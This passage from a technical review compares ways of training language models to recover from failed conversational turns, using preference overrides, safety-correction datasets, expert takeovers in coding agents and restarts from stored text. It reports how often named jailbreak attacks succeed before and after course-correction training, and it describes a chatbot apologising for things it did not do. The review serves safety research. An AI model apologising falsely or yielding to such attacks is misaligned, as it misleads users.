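| 30% | 23% | 76% | 498 | 248 |
| 50% | 34% | 94% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The weights become unstable because the few conversations with many overrides each represent many others. With p at 0.2 and eight turns, about 10 of the 1,000 conversations have five or more overrides, and on average those 10 account for more than a third of the total weight. Researchers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but shifts it back towards conversations that followed the chosen response.

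A preference model can learn without the weights if the data includes enough failure states, because each comparison is a valid label for its own context. The weights matter when estimating averages, such as how often conversations would succeed under a different rule.

None of the studies cited here tested random overrides with live raters, so the effect on a trained chatbot is unknown. At a 20 percent override rate, 59 percent of conversations include a response the rater rejected, but only 17 percent contain a failure, because most rejected responses are just slightly worse. Raters might also choose less carefully once they realise that the interface sometimes overrides their choices. In a consumer product, the company would be knowingly continuing conversations with worse answers for people who have real tasks.

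A developer could reduce this burden by overriding only strong preferences. Anthropic's raters indicated the strength of their preferences in 2022. Suppose raters express a strong preference exactly when one candidate fails and the other doesn't, which happens in 18 percent of turns. Choosing between the candidates by coin flip in only those turns would bring failure states back to 34 percent while overriding only 9 percent of choices. The data would still lack conversations that continue from a response that narrowly lost, such as a clarifying question that lost to a guess.

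A developer who also trains a chatbot to imitate these conversations needs to *mask* the bad response, as in MultiTalk, by keeping it only as context and excluding its words from the training loss.

### Recoveries written for bad responses

A developer can start from conversations that have already gone wrong. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) started with 7,049 excerpts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Each excerpt ended with an unsafe remark by either the person or the bot. One crowdworker wrote an objection to the remark, and another wrote a polite reply that accepted the criticism. After checks, the dataset contained 7,881 of these replies.

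Ung and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on the replies, mixed with ordinary conversation. After training, it apologised about 90 percent of the time when someone objected to an unsafe remark, up from 19 percent. In 83 percent of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the trained chatbot's reply more likely than the original's to lead to a civil conversation. They showed no significant preference between its replies and those written by people.

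The recoveries were formulaic, however. Five replies, all apologies, made up 85 percent of the trained chatbot's responses to objections. It could also apologise for things it hadn't done. When it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920 and the user called this sexist, it said sorry and promised to reflect. Ung and colleagues found that this became much worse when the training mixture had a small flaw, with descriptions of the speakers appearing only in the ordinary conversations. The chatbot seems to have treated their absence as a sign that it should apologise. When it chatted without them, 25 percent of its responses contained "sorry", and only 40 percent of those responses suited the context. Any developer who collects failed conversations separately runs this risk, because a model can learn to recognise which dataset a conversation came from instead of whether it has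 gone wrong.

The user objects in all these examples, so a model trained on them gets no practice with a user who believes a wrong answer and carries on, as happens when a rater misses the error. An apology also repairs very little because, as Ung and colleagues acknowledge, the chatbot would keep making the same mistake even after promising to reflect on it.

Preference comparisons can also start from a harmful answer. In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) took 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers from an existing dataset. They cut each answer off at four points, roughly one fifth of its length apart, and added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", which Llama 2 then continued into a correction. Adding a safe answer and the complete harmful one gave six responses per request, which they ranked by how early the harm stopped. They then compared every pair of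 the six, for a total of 750,000 comparisons.

Most of these pairs are, in effect, comparisons in a failure state. Two responses that begin with the same harmful opening o and continue with a and b enter direct preference optimisation only through the difference

log[new(o, a)/old(o, a)] − log[new(o, b)/old(o, b)] = log[new(a | o)/old(a | o)] − log[new(b | o)/old(b | o)]

In 10 of the 15 pairs per request, the opening cancels out, so training has no direct effect on how likely the model is to write it, and the result is the same as masking. The other five pairs compare the safe answer with one that contains harm.

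Xu and colleagues gave models the start of a harmful answer as if the models had written it, then counted how often they changed course within 32 tokens. Before any extra training, ten open models did so between 10 and 96 percent of the time, and larger models did not consistently score higher. Qwen2 scored 85 percent with 7 billion parameters and 18 percent with 72 billion. The next table gives results for the two models the researchers trained, including how often four automated attacks produced a harmful answer.

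| Measure | Llama 2 (7B), before → after | Qwen2 (7B), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a harmful opening | 61.6% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 86.9% |
| GCG attack succeeds | 71% → 39% | 67% → 46% |
| CipherChat attack succeeds | 75% → 50% | 50% → 25% |
| AutoDAN attack succeeds | 54% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| PAIR attack succeeds | 10% → 8% | 26% → 25% |

Two of the attacks became much less effective and the other two barely changed. Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1 percent, but Qwen2's score on MT-Bench, the only test of multi-turn conversations, fell from 8.41 to 7.95 out of 10. Llama 2's score rose from 6.27 to 6.93, so the effect on longer conversations was not consistent.

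*SAFER* (2025) applies the idea to a model that reasons about whether a request is safe before answering. Some of its preferred examples keep the beginning of a wrong judgement, then add correct reasoning and a suitable answer. A wrong judgement is closer to an ordinary mistake than going along with a harmful request is, but the error and its correction are still in a single response.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such examples need to teach a model to start a correction more than to complete one, at least when the failure is obvious. Researchers collected off-topic text that Llama 3.3 70B had produced while they interfered with its internal activity. They then stopped interfering and gave the model this text as the start of its own response. It tried to correct itself in only 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, but about 95 percent of those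 attempts succeeded. Comparisons provide practice in starting a correction when they pair a continuation that changes course with one that doesn't.

### Letting the model err before an expert takes over

Failures from old datasets may differ from those of the model in training. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, had the model supply its own. They worked with software agents, which are language models that fix problems in code by reading files, running commands and making edits over as many as 80 turns. The *student* is the model in training, and the *expert* is a stronger model. The procedure was:

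1. The student starts work on a problem.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It sees the full history in its own format, and nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier steps.
3. The expert continues until the run ends.
4. The researchers keep the run only if the fix passes every test, and discard it if the student finished before the switch.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns, with its own turns masked.

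They also measured how far apart students and experts drift. The students in this part had already learned to imitate the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on 10 problems and used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories have similar numbers. For groups of ten runs, they fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert:

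distance² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

The distance dipped until around turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose steadily. It stayed very low between different groups of the expert's own runs. This is direct evidence of covariate shift that worsens over a run, even after imitation training. The distance doesn't measure mistakes, though, because a student can reach the same fix by a different route. Late turns also come only from runs that are still going, which are probably the difficult ones. Ten runs are also very few for estimating covariance in 4,096 dimensions.

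The table shows how many of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified the 32-billion-parameter student solved after each kind of training.

| Training runs added | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 complete expert runs and 961 takeovers | 39.0% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |
| Takeovers without masking | 31.8% |
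| Takeovers with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

When half of the expert's complete runs were replaced with takeovers, keeping the total number of runs about the same, the trained model solved 23 more problems. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison with other published models is less clear because the strongest similar model, trained on about 5,000 complete expert runs, scored 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it but 40.2 percent in its developers' report.

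The sixth row shows that without masking, the student gained almost nothing from the expert's help. For a 7B student, however, masking made no difference. Training the 32B student on only its own successful runs made it considerably worse. Switching later seemed slightly better than switching early (32.6 percent for turns 16 to 30 and 31 percent for turns 0 to 6), but the difference is eight problems.

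This method also selects its data, because it keeps only failures that the expert managed to repair. For the 32B student, 62 percent of takeover runs passed their tests on the main set of problems, but only 12 percent did on an additional, harder set. Lauffer and colleagues also removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. This helped, but it discards rescues from these loops. In the paper's example of a successful takeover, the student reads files more than 20 times in a row before the expert steps in, so the rule as described would have removed it. Loops were still the most common reason the trained 32B model ended without submitting a fix.

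*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers with a method closer to random overrides. At every turn, the expert acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise. Whichever one acts, the expert writes what it would have done, and the student trains only on that. β falls towards zero during training, so the contexts increasingly come from the student alone. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved.

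| Training | Qwen3 (4B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's own runs, scored word by word by the expert | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and expert alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Random alternation beat takeovers by only 12 or 13 problems, which could be chance. Its advantage of 4.4 and 6.4 points over complete expert runs is more convincing because it appears with both students and is in the same direction as the earlier results for takeovers.

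Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's word choices diverged from the expert's in contexts the student had produced. When the student trained on complete expert runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With alternation or takeovers, it stayed near 0.10. The rise suggests that a student can keep getting better at imitating an expert's runs while getting worse in its own runs.

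A weak student has a different problem, because its own runs may go wrong so early that the expert has nothing useful to add. Anthropic's red-teaming data had the same problem, with many failure states but few good responses to them. Letting the expert act often at first keeps the early contexts recoverable. After about 3,000 training examples, alternating between the expert and the student had reached 20 percent on a set of 100 problems, compared with 13 percent for training on the student's own runs.

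Neither experiment shows whether models got better at recovering from a failed command. Li and colleagues report that only about 2 percent of runs ended without a fix after training with alternation, and that none of those failed because of tool errors. Of the 32B student's runs without a submission, Lauffer and colleagues attributed 25 percent to tool errors before training and 28 percent afterwards. A direct test would insert the same failed command into each model's history and count how often the model works around it.

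Takeovers would be harder to arrange in chat than in software, where tests can reject bad repairs. In chat, someone would have to judge whether the advice given after a misunderstanding was good. A human expert could take over, but reading a long conversation to write one reply is slow. A model would be faster, but it may continue in the style of the bad history or fail to recognise the mistake.

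### Restarting from stored contexts

Reinforcement learning can start partway through a conversation. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) restart the model from text that it or an earlier version has written. They train a preference model on human comparisons. Then, for each training example, they pick a random stored response, cut it off at a random point, and have the current model continue from there. The preference model scores the result, and a penalty keeps the current model from moving too far from the model that training began with.

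Restarting is easy with a language model because it only requires feeding in the earlier text. A robot would have to return physically to the same position. Bai and colleagues similarly used whole conversations from their comparison data as prompts, but Chang and colleagues can also restart in the middle of a response.

"Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF" proves that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the trained model does at least about as well as any model whose behaviour the stored data covers. It also reports better results than two standard methods on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge. Neither result is about whether the model learns to recover from mistakes. The guarantee depends on what the developer stored. In the algorithm, the stored texts are unfiltered outputs of the starting model, so they include its mistakes as often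 as it made them. If a developer instead restarts generation only from contexts that raters selected, the model gets little practice with failures.

Rejected responses could fill part of this gap without new data collection, because every comparison dataset already contains them. In the houseplant conversation, training could restart halfway through R1, after the advice to water the basil twice a day, and reward the model for correcting itself. Restarting after all of R1 would require a user message that nobody wrote. A simulated user could supply one, with the risks described earlier. The preference model is another weak point, because it has to rank attempts at recovery but was trained on few of them.

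A developer can also restart from failure states more often than they occur. If 3.9 percent of stored contexts contain a failure and half of all restarts should come from them, the developer would have to sample each of these contexts about 25 times as often as one without a failure. The model might then memorize those particular mistakes. Stored contexts also become outdated, because a model that has improved no longer makes many of the mistakes in them.

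### Whose failures the model practises on

The table compares the methods by who made the mistakes and who supplies a better response.

| Method | Who made the failures | Where better responses come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random overrides | The sampling model | Its next candidates | Both may be bad |
| *SaFeRDialogues* | Older chatbots and people provoking them | Crowdworkers | The user always objects |
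| *Course-Correction* | Whatever wrote the harmful answers in an existing dataset | Llama 2, after a fixed phrase | The correction comes within one response |
| Expert takeover | The model in training | A stronger model | Only repairable failures remain |
| Random alternation | The model in training, and sometimes the expert | A stronger model | The expert must respond at every turn |
| Restarts from stored text | Usually an earlier version of the model | The model's own attempts | The preference model must recognise a good recovery |

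Takeovers and alternation produce failures most like those the deployed model will make. Random overrides do so only if the sampling model is similar to the one being trained. *SaFeRDialogues* and *Course-Correction* rely mostly on failures that someone had already looked for, namely unsafe remarks or harmful answers. They are unlikely to help with a misread request or an invented source unless learning to correct one kind of mistake carries over to others.

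Realistic failures become harder to find as a model improves. If a model fails on 2 percent of its turns, a developer needs about 13,000 four-turn conversations to obtain 1,000 contexts with a failure. With users whose questions make it fail on 15.5 percent of turns, about 2,000 conversations are enough, so collecting data where the model is weak is more efficient. If an expert takes over at a random point, nobody needs to find the failure first, but the expert can only repair mistakes it recognises.
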